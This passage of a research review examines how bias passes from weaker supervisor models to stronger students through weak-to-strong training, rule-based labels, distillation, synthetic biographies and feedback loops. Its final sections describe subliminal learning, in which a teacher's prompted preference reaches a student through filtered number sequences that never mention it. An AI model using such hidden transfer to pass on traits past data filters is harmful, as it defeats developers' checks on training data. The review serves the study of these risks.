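At similarity $s$, the student's disparity is $0.8s^2$ if the transfer set has the same 10% minority share and $0.8s$ if it is balanced. At $s = 1$, the student's disparity equals the supervisor's, 0.8. At any similarity between 0 and 1, the student's disparity is smaller than the supervisor's, but balancing the transfer set makes it larger than it would otherwise be. At $s = 0.5$, balancing doubles the disparity and raises the error for both groups.

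Balancing the data, a standard way to help a minority, normally means adding minority examples with correct labels. Here the extra examples carry labels from a supervisor that saw few minority examples and is least reliable on them.

The last two rows show why we should not look only at disparity. At $s = 0$ the student is equally accurate for both groups whether or not the transfer set is balanced, but balancing raises the error by 0.16 in both groups.

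A student can also have a disparity when its supervisor has none. Suppose the supervisor's training set is balanced, so the supervisor's disparity is zero, but the minority makes up only 10% of the transfer set. At $s = 0.5$, the student then has a disparity of 0.2, with the larger error on the *majority*. Balancing both datasets brings the disparity to zero.

The derivation seems to contain a mistake, but the mistake doesn't change the direction of these comparisons. A model's error on an equal mix of two groups must lie between its errors on the two groups, and the published formulas can violate this. Liu, Dong and Lei give $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, $\eta_u = 0.1$ and $\Xi = 0$ as a case where the student does worse than its supervisor on a balanced test set, provided that the groups are far enough apart. But under their formulas, the student does better than the supervisor on each group. In units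 of $\|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$, the student's group-dependent error is 0.09 on both groups, while the supervisor's is 0.16 on the majority and 0.36 on the minority.

This appears to be because the proof uses $\eta^2$ in the covariance of the group features, where a mixture of two groups requires $\eta$. The proof therefore leaves out the variation between groups. Restoring it lowers the supervisor's disparity in the example from 0.8 to about 0.73. At $s = 0.5$, the student's disparity is then about 0.22 with the unbalanced transfer set and 0.44 with the balanced one, so balancing still doubles it.

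The result at $s = 0$ changes more. With a balanced transfer set, the student's disparity is about 0.15, well below the supervisor's, so low similarity reduces inherited disparity but does not remove it. Some disparity remains because both models' features still shift with group membership. The student can therefore partly predict the supervisor's group feature from its own, even if the two are unrelated within each group.

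### What happened with images

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the theory on four image datasets with five pretrained vision models, among them ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2. In each of the ten possible pairs, the more accurate model was the student. They froze the pretrained features and trained only the classification head. All the test sets were balanced.

In one set of experiments, the supervisor trained on data with the dataset's original, very small minority share. The researchers raised the minority's share of the transfer set from that level to 50%. The table's last two columns show how many of the ten pairs had a *lower* student gain over the supervisor after this increase.

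| Dataset | Correlated attributes | Original minority share | Lower gain in average accuracy | Lower gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 5% | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 0.5% | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog, and indoors or outdoors | 5% | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 9 | No defined worst group |

Since the supervisor stayed the same, a lower gain means a less accurate student. More balanced data therefore reduced average accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons and accuracy on the worst-off group in 22 of 30. This is good evidence that balancing the transfer set is not a safe default when the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, although accuracy on the worst-off group did not fall for about a quarter of the pairs.

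By contrast, when the supervisor was trained on balanced data, raising the minority's share of the transfer set from zero increased the average gain in 36 of 40 comparisons and the worst-group gain in 29 of 30. Both sets of results fit the prediction that students do best when the minority's share is similar in the supervisor's training data and the transfer set.

The experiments are less informative about disparity because they track average and worst-group accuracy, both of which can fall while the gap between groups stays the same or narrows. They also do not report $\Xi$ for the ten pairs, so the part of the theory about similarity is supported only by simulations with artificial data.

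*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether the similarity between a supervisor and a student language model before weak-to-strong training predicts the student's gain. The test covered four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other. This supports the general idea of filtering, but the test did not examine groups separately.

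### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a repair for cases in which the minority shares differ. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the part of the transfer set on which the student is most confident and train the student on it again. The labels are still the supervisor's, but the loss is different:

$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit. If the student gives a weak label only a 1% chance, cross-entropy charges it 4.6, while the new loss with $q = 0.7$ charges about 1.4. A confident student therefore feels less pressure to adopt a label that is probably wrong.

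Compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, the repair improved worst-group accuracy by these relative amounts, averaged over model pairs:

| Dataset | Unbalanced supervisor data, balanced transfer set | Balanced supervisor data, unbalanced transfer set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 10.1% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 3.7% | 11.8% | 7.7% |

These gains are percentages of the original accuracy, so a gain of 21.1% would take a group from 50% accuracy to about 61%, and one of 3.8% would take it to about 52%. The effect is large on Waterbirds but small on BFFHQ, the only dataset of people. Average accuracy also rose in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, dataset and setting, so the repair did not generally help the worst-off group at the expense of others.

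With an unbalanced supervisor, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority, so the filter threw out most of the minority examples. This helped because many of the discarded examples had wrong labels, although earlier it seemed a likely way for filters to widen gaps. On Waterbirds, keeping all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to the ordinary loss lowered it by only 2.4.

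We should be cautious about using such a filter in practice, because one that removes most of a group's examples leaves the student relying on what it learned about that group in pretraining. This may work for common birds but fail for people whom the pretraining data also underrepresent.

The method needs no group labels during training. But the researchers tuned both the size of the confident subset and $q$, and the validation images they describe come from the balanced, correctly labelled test data. A developer who doesn't know the groups would have no such set to tune on, and might see smaller gains.

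### How far these results reach

All results on groups so far are for linear heads on fixed features. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes its features too, so the model could learn to express an error that it would have filtered out with fixed features. Liu, Dong and Lei defend the linear model as an approximation to fine-tuning that stays close to the pretrained model, and they leave training that moves further from it to future work. We should therefore rely on the approximation less the longer a student trains on weak labels.

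A bigger limitation is that, in this theory, the supervisor treats groups unevenly only because it was trained on too few noisy labels, a problem that additional true labels would fix. But many real supervisors have systematic biases, for instance because the people who labelled their training data applied a biased rule.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study weak labels with systematic errors. They treat a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different ways of answering a question, and assume that alignment changes how often the model uses each one. The weak labels are biased even when we know which concept produced them. In this setting, a student trained on a combination of weak labels and its original data settles on a wrong answer, and more data of either kind does not correct it.

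Somerstep and colleagues show that some error also remains if the strong model writes its own labels, using the weak labels as hints. They construct an idealised procedure that reaches the right answer, so the data contain the information needed, but they don't consider the procedure practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their analysis doesn't deal with demographic groups, but it suggests that enlarging the transfer set, which removes some of the disparity in Liu, Dong and Lei's theory, would not be enough if the supervisor consistently underrated one group.

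A gap in error rates is also different from a demographic parity difference, and the "minority" can be a combination of attributes rather than a demographic group. In BFFHQ, the majority is young women and old men, and the minority is young men and old women. Suppose a model predicting age on the balanced test set makes no mistakes on the majority and gets 20% of each minority subgroup wrong. Its accuracy is then 90% for both men and women, but it predicts "old" for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a demographic parity difference of 20 percentage points.

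In this example the demographic parity difference, 0.20, happens to equal the error gap between majority and minority because the test set is balanced and the mistakes are symmetrical. The two would not generally match on the Adult data, where men and women have different rates of high income.

With this caveat, the theory may explain the Adult result. The supervisor and student came from the same model family and had the same pretraining data, so their group features may well have been similar. If the two datasets also had similar shares of men and women, the formula predicts that the student would inherit nearly all of the supervisor's disparity. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment measured demographic parity but not how similar the models' features were.

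Li and Cai prove that no check for inherited errors works in general without true labels. Measuring how often student and supervisor disagree on each group, for example, is not enough. The proof constructs two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and student predictions but different true labels, so a developer cannot distinguish them with any amount of unlabelled data. Training on one of the supervisors lowers the average squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other.

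Some true labels are therefore necessary, but a small random sample may contain very few from the affected group. If a minority makes up 0.5% of the population, as in the original BFFHQ training data, a random sample of 200 true labels has about a 37% chance of including no one from it. Sampling from each group separately avoids this problem if the developer knows who belongs to which group.

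## Do biased labels produce a more biased model?

Biased labels can make a model far more biased than true labels would, but they don't always. Liu, Dong and Lei's theory does not cover labels with a systematic bias against one group. The best evidence on such labels comes from two settings outside weak-to-strong training: weak supervision, where people label data with rules instead of by hand, and distillation, where a large teacher model produces labels for a smaller student.

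### Labels from cheap rules

In *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023), Shin, Cromp and colleagues compared models trained on true labels with models trained on weak labels. For the Adult census data, they wrote nine rules, each guessing a person's income from one attribute, such as education, marital status or occupation. A program called Snorkel estimated how reliable each rule was without using true labels, and merged the guesses into one label per person. They then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the merged labels.

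They measured the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity gap. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates, one of the two rates that equalised odds compares.

| Dataset | Source of weak labels | Parity difference, true labels | Parity difference, weak labels | Opportunity gap, true labels | Opportunity gap, weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
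| Adult | Rules | 0.216 | 0.475 | 0.331 | 0.325 |
| Bank Marketing | Rules | 0.128 | 0.543 | 0.117 | 0.450 |
| CivilComments | Word lists | 0.083 | 0.560 | 0.091 | 0.546 |
| HateXplain | Word lists and pretrained models | 0.238 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| CelebA | Pretrained models | 0.307 | 0.308 | 0.125 | 0.193 |
| UTKFace | Pretrained models | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.073 |

Weak labels more than doubled the parity difference on the first three datasets. On the other three, where pretrained models supplied some or all of the labels, the difference changed much less, and on HateXplain it fell. The weak supervisor in weak-to-strong training is also a pretrained model, so the last three datasets are probably a better guide to that kind of training.

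One or two rules seem to cause most of the bias. On Adult, the marital status rule has a parity difference of 0.447 when applied alone and the relationship rule has 0.381, while the other seven rules have 0.10 or less. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or non-toxic, one rule labels a comment toxic merely for containing a word from a list about race and nationality, which includes "white", "black", "african" and "chinese". That rule has a parity difference of 0.634, and no other rule exceeds 0.055.

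On Adult, the equal opportunity gap barely changed while the parity difference more than doubled, so anyone who checked only equal opportunity would have concluded that the weak labels did no harm. About 30% of the men in the data and 11% of the women have high incomes. Even if the model had found every high-earning man, a gap of 0.325 in true positive rates would produce a parity difference of at most about 0.23. At least half of the 0.475 parity difference must therefore come from false positives, mostly men wrongly predicted to have high incomes.

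### Why a rule can work for only one group

Shin and colleagues explain uneven accuracy with a model based on distance. Each rule has a centre, the kind of case on which it works best, and becomes less reliable further away. If $\theta$ is the rule's strength and $d$ is a case's distance from the centre, their model implies that the rule is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\theta/(1+d)}}.$$

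With $\theta = 1.5$, the rule is right 95% of the time at its centre, 82% at a distance of 1 and 65% at a distance of 4.

Their example is a bank that uses a credit score threshold to label loan applicants. Immigrants have usually had less time to build a credit history, so their scores are lower than those of equally reliable borrowers who have lived in the country longer. This moves immigrants away from the cases where the threshold works, so it mislabels them more often.

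Shin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the true labels would allow a perfectly fair classifier. As one group moves further from the centre, the rule's accuracy on that group falls towards chance (50%), while its accuracy on the other group stays the same. They call such rules "arbitrarily unfair", although the accuracy gap cannot exceed 50 points in this model. Accuracy also fell with distance on the Adult dataset, where one rule was right for 90% to 100% of cases in one group and 60% to 70% in the other.

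The model fits the marital status rule less well. It uses distance from a centre to explain why a rule makes more mistakes about one group, but a rule can also favour a group because the attribute it uses is more common in that group. In the Adult data, a far larger share of men than women are married, so a rule based on marriage labels the sexes differently even where it is reasonably accurate.

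### Borrowing labels from the better-served group

Shin and colleagues correct a rule by first estimating its accuracy on each group from how the rules' votes agree with one another, which requires no true labels. If the accuracies differ enough, they match each person in the group where the rule is less accurate to the most similar person in the other group, and give that person the rule's vote on the match. In the bank's case, an immigrant would get the label that the threshold gives to a comparable applicant with a longer credit history.

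Similar people in the two groups may have different recorded features, so two versions of the method first shift one group's data to line up with the other's. They use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. One version applies the same linear map to every point, and the other (Sinkhorn) moves each point separately.

On Bank Marketing, where the model predicts whether a customer will accept an offer, all three versions raised accuracy from 67% to between 85% and 89% and reduced the parity difference from 0.543 to about 0.1, slightly below the result with true labels. Fairness and accuracy improved together because much of the unfairness came from plain mistakes.

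The results on Adult were worse:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity difference | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 82.4% | 0.216 | 0.331 |
| Weak labels, uncorrected | 71.7% | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| Matching only | 72.0% | 0.439 | 0.273 |
| Matching after Sinkhorn transport | 72.3% | 0.429 | 0.261 |
| Matching after a linear map | 56.0% | 0.893 | 0.980 |
| Linear map, with records rewritten as sentences | 70.0% | 0.015 | 0.138 |

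With the linear map, the model predicted high incomes for at least 89% of one group and at most 11% of the other. Shin and colleagues suspect this happened because Adult stores categories such as occupation as columns of zeros and ones. After a linear map, such a column might contain 0.4, which matches no real occupation, so the "most similar" person may not be similar. When they rewrote each record as a sentence and measured similarity with BERT, a small language model, the parity difference fell to 0.015. A developer without true labels might not have noticed the failure in time to fix it.

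This correction would be hard to use in weak-to-strong training. It requires knowing everyone's group membership and having several sources of labels to compare, but a strong student usually has one supervisor.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that needs only one set of labels. The labels are outlines of objects in images, and the bias studied is systematic, such as outlines that are consistently too tight for one group. They train models on part of the data, run them on the rest and count, for each group, how often a confident prediction contradicts the label. They also record whether the labels cover too much or too little.

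A developer could do something similar with a strong student by counting how often it confidently disagrees with the supervisor for each group. Parikh and colleagues warn that such disagreements may reflect the model's own systematic errors, which fits Li and Cai's proof that no check works in general without true labels. Their method for reducing the bias also requires a reference group with cleaner labels, and choosing the wrong group could make the bias worse.

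### Softer labels from a larger teacher

Distillation is closer to weak-to-strong training because the labels come from a single model. They are usually soft, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how soft. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$, the label gives that answer the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a teacher gives "smiling" a score of 4 and "not smiling" a score of 0. The label's probability for "smiling" is then 98% at temperature $T=1$, 60% at $T=10$ and 52% at $T=40$. Moderate softening gives the student more information about which cases were difficult for the teacher, but at very high temperatures all the labels are nearly the same.

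In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) measured how temperature affects fairness. They trained image models to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and language models to detect toxic posts in HateXplain. The student's loss weighted the teacher's labels at 80% and the true labels at 20%. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on true labels alone. The gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The equalised odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

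| Task and groups | Measure | Teacher | Small model, true labels only | Student, $T=1$ | Student, $T=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by age | Demographic parity | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 9.01 |
| Smiling, by age | Equalised odds | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Toxicity, by mention of gender | Demographic parity | 1.10 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 0.76 |
| Toxicity, by mention of gender | Equalised odds | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
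| Toxicity, by mention of race | Demographic parity | 1.64 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.16 |
| Toxicity, by mention of race | Equalised odds | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |

Higher temperatures made the student fairer in every row, and fairer than its teacher in four of the six. The improvement stopped at extreme temperatures, and at $T=40$ the parity difference for smiling was back up to 10.12.

Softer labels may have helped because they made the student copy its teacher more closely. In every row of the table, the teacher was fairer than a small model trained on true labels, so a closer copy of the teacher would also be fairer. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, support this explanation. As they raised the temperature from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which the student's relative accuracy differed significantly from the teacher's fell from 314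 to 86. The number on which it differed significantly from that of a small model trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 408.

Copying can't explain why some students became fairer than their teachers. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest that learning from the teacher makes the student give more weight to demographic attributes, but they do not test this. The loss also included the true labels, which may have helped make these students fairer.

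### When distillation loses debiasing

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether a student keeps the benefit of its teacher's debiasing, and their result was less favourable. Debiasing here means training that discourages reliance on spurious correlations, or shortcuts. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may just check whether the two share many words, which fails on test questions written to defeat the shortcut.

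Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary training and eight debiasing methods on two text and two image datasets, using four model families in five sizes each. On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below on the hard cases. Judging by these averages alone, the gap between ordinary and hard cases was about 2 points wider for students than for teachers.

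The paper's table gives a much larger difference of 12.7 points for this gap, but that number is inconsistent with the other two, so the separate scores are safer to rely on. Even if every student had lost on one test and gained on the other, the difference would be at most about 12.4 points.

They also compared distilled students with models of the same size that used the same debiasing method but had no teacher. Distillation improved performance on ordinary data but barely changed it on the hard cases, so the distilled models depended more on shortcuts. A larger teacher did not reliably help. Students learned best from teachers close to their own size, and distilling through a series of gradually smaller models reduced the loss on hard cases from 7.3 to 5.9 points. Better training data reduced it further, to 5.4.

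These findings conflict less with Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's than they seem to. In both sets of experiments, small models tended to have larger gaps than big ones, and at $T=1$ Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's students were also less fair than their teachers. The main difference is that Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared their students with small models that had no help with fairness, so a fairer teacher could improve fairness, while Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with small models that already had debiasing.

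The measures differ too. A student can satisfy demographic parity, predicting smiles at similar rates for young and old people, while still relying on a shortcut that fails on unusual photographs. Cheng and colleagues did not measure demographic parity, so their results are not evidence that it gets worse in distillation.

### Recent results on language and speech models

Studies from 2026 find that distilled models can become more or less biased, and that the result often depends on how bias is measured. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, distilled models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into students with 1 to 3.8 billion. Rath measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". A biased model instead picks the person who fits a stereotype.

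Where the original small model reliably chose "unknown", distillation preserved that choice a few percentage points less often than ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts with human-written answers. Common bias scores either did not show this loss or showed an improvement.

For example, one student named a person in 99% of the questions where the context contradicted the stereotype before distillation, but in only 60% afterwards. Its bias score seemed to improve by 20 points, largely because a model that answers "unknown" can't give a stereotyped answer. Among the questions where it did name someone, the improvement was under 5 points, and its accuracy had fallen by a third. Rath also found that rerunning one original model with a different random seed turned 27% of its "unknown" answers into stereotyped ones, so a single run can easily suggest a change that isn't real.

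In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied language models that developers had turned into reasoning models. With neutral instructions, models distilled from stronger reasoning models gave stereotyped responses 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for matched models without the reasoning training. Kini and colleagues did not compare the distilled models with their teachers. The distilled models may have absorbed bias from the teachers' text, or training on reasoning may have weakened earlier training against stereotypes.

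Results were more favourable in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, compared three distilled versions of the speech model Whisper with their larger teachers. Gaps between demographic groups narrowed in 21 of 27 comparisons, and most of the exceptions involved a single pair of models. Pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting some of its weights, had the opposite effect. Removing half of the largest model's weights raised the word error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers.

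A gap can also narrow because a model has become worse for the group it used to serve best. Ginjala and colleagues measure gaps as the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. When they stored one model's weights at lower precision, the error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian speakers and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African speakers. The ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.3, although the difference in percentage points grew slightly. Distillation also raised overall errors, so some of the improvement there may have the same cause.

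### Which findings hold when the student is larger?

Systematic bias in the labels probably still reaches a larger student. Shin and colleagues' classifier was not pretrained, while a large model may have learned enough about incomes or toxic language in pretraining to resist some bad labels. But a strong student tends to copy errors that its features can express, and errors that correlate with marital status or the mention of a group are easy to express. This is consistent with Pawelczyk and colleagues' result on Adult, where an unprotected student was about as unfair as its supervisor.

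The benefit of higher temperatures is much less likely to carry over to weak-to-strong training. In Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's experiments, the teacher was the larger and fairer model, and copying it more closely helped. If a weak supervisor is less fair than the strong student would be with true labels, closer copying should make the student less fair. Weak-to-strong training also lacks the true labels that made up a fifth of their loss. Softer labels might still help if the supervisor has a fairness safeguard, since copying it closely could then make the student fairer.

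The loss of debiasing is harder to predict. If small students lose it because they lack the capacity to match their teachers, a larger student should lose less. But a larger student can also learn the supervisor's remaining bias more precisely. Cheng and colleagues never trained a student larger than its teacher, and their finding that similar sizes work best may not apply to that case, because a large model can easily fit a small supervisor's labels.

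The narrowing caused by extra errors should mostly disappear, since a strong student usually makes fewer errors than its supervisor. Rath's problem with "unknown" answers does not depend on which model is larger, so it could affect any student that learns from its supervisor when to decline.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training the same large model separately on labels from a fair small supervisor and a biased one, at several temperatures. If copying explains the effect of temperature, softer labels should make each student more like its supervisor, so the biased supervisor's student should become less fair as the temperature rises from 1 to about 10.

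## Can bias pass through text written by a weaker model?

A supervisor that writes whole texts can pass on more bias than a supervisor that only supplies labels, because its text also determines which people appear in the training data and how they are described. The student can learn bias from this visible content. It can also pick up a preference from text that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers. This effect is called subliminal learning. It is strong between copies of the same model but usually weak between different models, so visible bias is probably the bigger problem when a small model trains a larger one.

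### Biased biographies

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mixtures of human text and text the models had written. For their main gender experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 biographies of people in six professions. The model had written 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these, depending on the run. Some prompts invited bias, for example by describing a man and a woman in the same job and asking for a biography of the outstanding one. A "neutral" prompt gave no hint about gender.

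With every kind of prompt and at every share, the fine-tuned model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but with most prompts the increase was larger for men. The smallest share, 5%, is only 180 biographies, so any harmless amount of such text for this model is probably very small.

The results for culture depended on the task. Even small shares of generated text made the model worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, and larger shares made it worse still. On tasks less directly about bias, such as detecting spam, shares of 10% and 20% generally improved performance, so a developer who checked only those tasks would conclude that the generated text was helping.

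Counting how often each group appears would not have revealed the problem either. With the neutral prompt, the model wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, but accuracy still fell for women. The biographies of women may have been more stereotyped or less informative, though Li and colleagues attribute the result to an imbalance in pretraining. Part of the effect could also come from having fewer human-written biographies, since the total stayed at 3,600 as the generated share grew.

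The direction of the bias also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 biographies with generated ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the mixture, the salaries it recommended fell for men and rose for women. They suggest that earlier fairness training had made this model favour women, and that fine-tuning on its own text reinforced the tendency.

Because all these models were trained on their own text, the experiments can't separate the bias in the text from the bias already in the student. A strong student may have different tendencies from its supervisor, which could add to the supervisor's bias or partly offset it. Li and colleagues leave training on another model's text to future work.

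They also tried three remedies: adding a warning that the text may contain bias, masking words that identify a group, and adding a loss term that pulls the model's internal representations of generated text towards those of real text. Each helped in some settings, but none worked reliably across tasks and kinds of bias.

### Repeated training on model outputs

Bias can grow if each model in a series trains on the previous one's outputs. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto found that the growth depends on how closely a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data.

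Suppose 70% of the nurses in the data are women, and a model learns this share exactly. If it samples at temperature 1, about 70% of the nurses it writes about will be women. At temperature 0.5, which favours likely answers, the share rises to 84%, and a second model that learns from this text and samples in the same way will produce 97%. If a model always picks the most likely answer, the share reaches 100% in the first round. At temperature 0.9 the share rises more slowly, to 72% after one round and 81% after five. These calculations assume that the model chooses a nurse's sex in a single step, so real text won't match them exactly.

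Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built on this work and tested such series of models with image data. They trained each classifier on its predecessor's labels in one setting, and each image generator on its predecessor's images in another. When they combined the two on the CelebA photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Choosing training batches that represented each combination of attributes reduced the harm.

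Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a language model of 0.5 billion parameters on biographies in five rounds. They first used 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. In each later round, the latest model read the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, so a little over half of the training text was synthetic. In the "continued" runs, they then trained that same model on the resulting text. In the "fresh start" runs, they restarted from the same earlier checkpoint each time.

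The main fairness score is the average, across professions, of the squared difference between men's and women's true positive rates. A higher score is worse. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Training text | Bias score, continued | MMLU, continued | Bias score, fresh start | MMLU, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
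| Round 1 | 15.84 | 42.0% | 17.51 | 42.2% |
| Round 2 | 15.37 | 39.5% | 17.40 | 40.3% |
| Round 3 | 15.90 | 35.5% | 14.15 | 39.9% |
| Round 4 | 20.37 | 33.8% | 18.34 | 39.3% |
| Round 5 | 19.38 | 32.1% | 17.92 | 39.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the bias score rose while MMLU hardly moved. The bias score also rose in the first round of two other series, in which the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. In the continued runs, the largest jump in bias came in round 4, after MMLU had already fallen by more than 6 points. The fresh-start bias score fell by 3 points in one round and rose by 4 in the next, so a single change of that size may be noise.

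A falling score can also be a bad sign. When the model wrote whole biographies and training continued from round to round, the score peaked at 18.82 and then fell back to 13.45. By then its MMLU accuracy was down to 24.6%, about chance, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The model had probably become less biased only because it had become worse at the task.

The fresh-start runs are the closest to weak-to-strong training, because the student is not the model that wrote the text. They suggest that a single round can increase bias. But the writer and the student were the same size and shared an origin, so it is unclear how the text would affect a much larger student.

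### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model's preference can survive even very strict filtering of the text it writes, although filtering can in principle remove visible bias. They gave a language model, the teacher, a prompt such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest, without the owl prompt. The student often began to name owls as its favourite animal.

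Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. They asked each student for its favourite animal with 50 differently worded questions, 20 times each. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats, students named cats between 3% and 87% of the time, depending on the fine-tuning method.

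Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Suppose both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its preference through a small change $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. If the student trains to match the teacher's outputs under squared error, its first step is approximately

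$$\eta\, J^\top J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta^\top(\eta\, J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore can't start by moving away from the teacher's change, and moves towards that change whenever it affects the numbers at all. The prompts don't have to relate to owls. If the student starts from different weights, its own $J'$ replaces one of the two $J$s, and the product can be negative.

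This argument does not quite cover a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such a prompt acts roughly like adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce that direction. Preferences that a steering vector could not induce, such as one for raccoons, did not transfer. The vectors also helped most in predicting text from the model they came from, which fits the argument that shared weights matter.

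### Does subliminal learning depend on low-rank fine-tuning?

Many developers fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank controls the size of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt. Nief and colleagues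 therefore regard subliminal learning as fragile.

Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. The smallest adapters need a much higher learning rate. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell as rank increased. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the student had 500,000 different examples. Repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times was less effective than adding new ones.

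One proposed explanation is that the student learns a general liking for cats because this is a simple way to account for many slight irregularities in the numbers. A student with many trainable parameters and little data can memorise the examples instead, but a small adapter or a large dataset makes that harder. Penalties that keep the weights small also increased transfer. If this explanation is right, some ordinary precautions against overfitting increase hidden transfer.

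The effect therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA makes it easier to produce. The 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result, because Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. The system prompt remains a practical problem, because a test with the wrong prompt could miss nearly all of the effect.

### Students can acquire a related trait

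Checking a student only for its teacher's own preference can also miss bias that has passed between them. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities and measured how its student's preference for all 30 changed. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald sometimes increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

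The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, whereas a random ranking of 30 traits would put it first in about 30. In the other 678 cases, at least one other trait gained more. The gains were concentrated among similar traits, such as colours of similar hue or cities in the same region. If social biases behave in the same way, a supervisor biased against one nationality might make its student biased against several neighbouring ones.

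Zhao and Zhong studied only teachers and students that started from the same checkpoint, so the same pattern may not appear when the checkpoints differ.

### Transfer between different models

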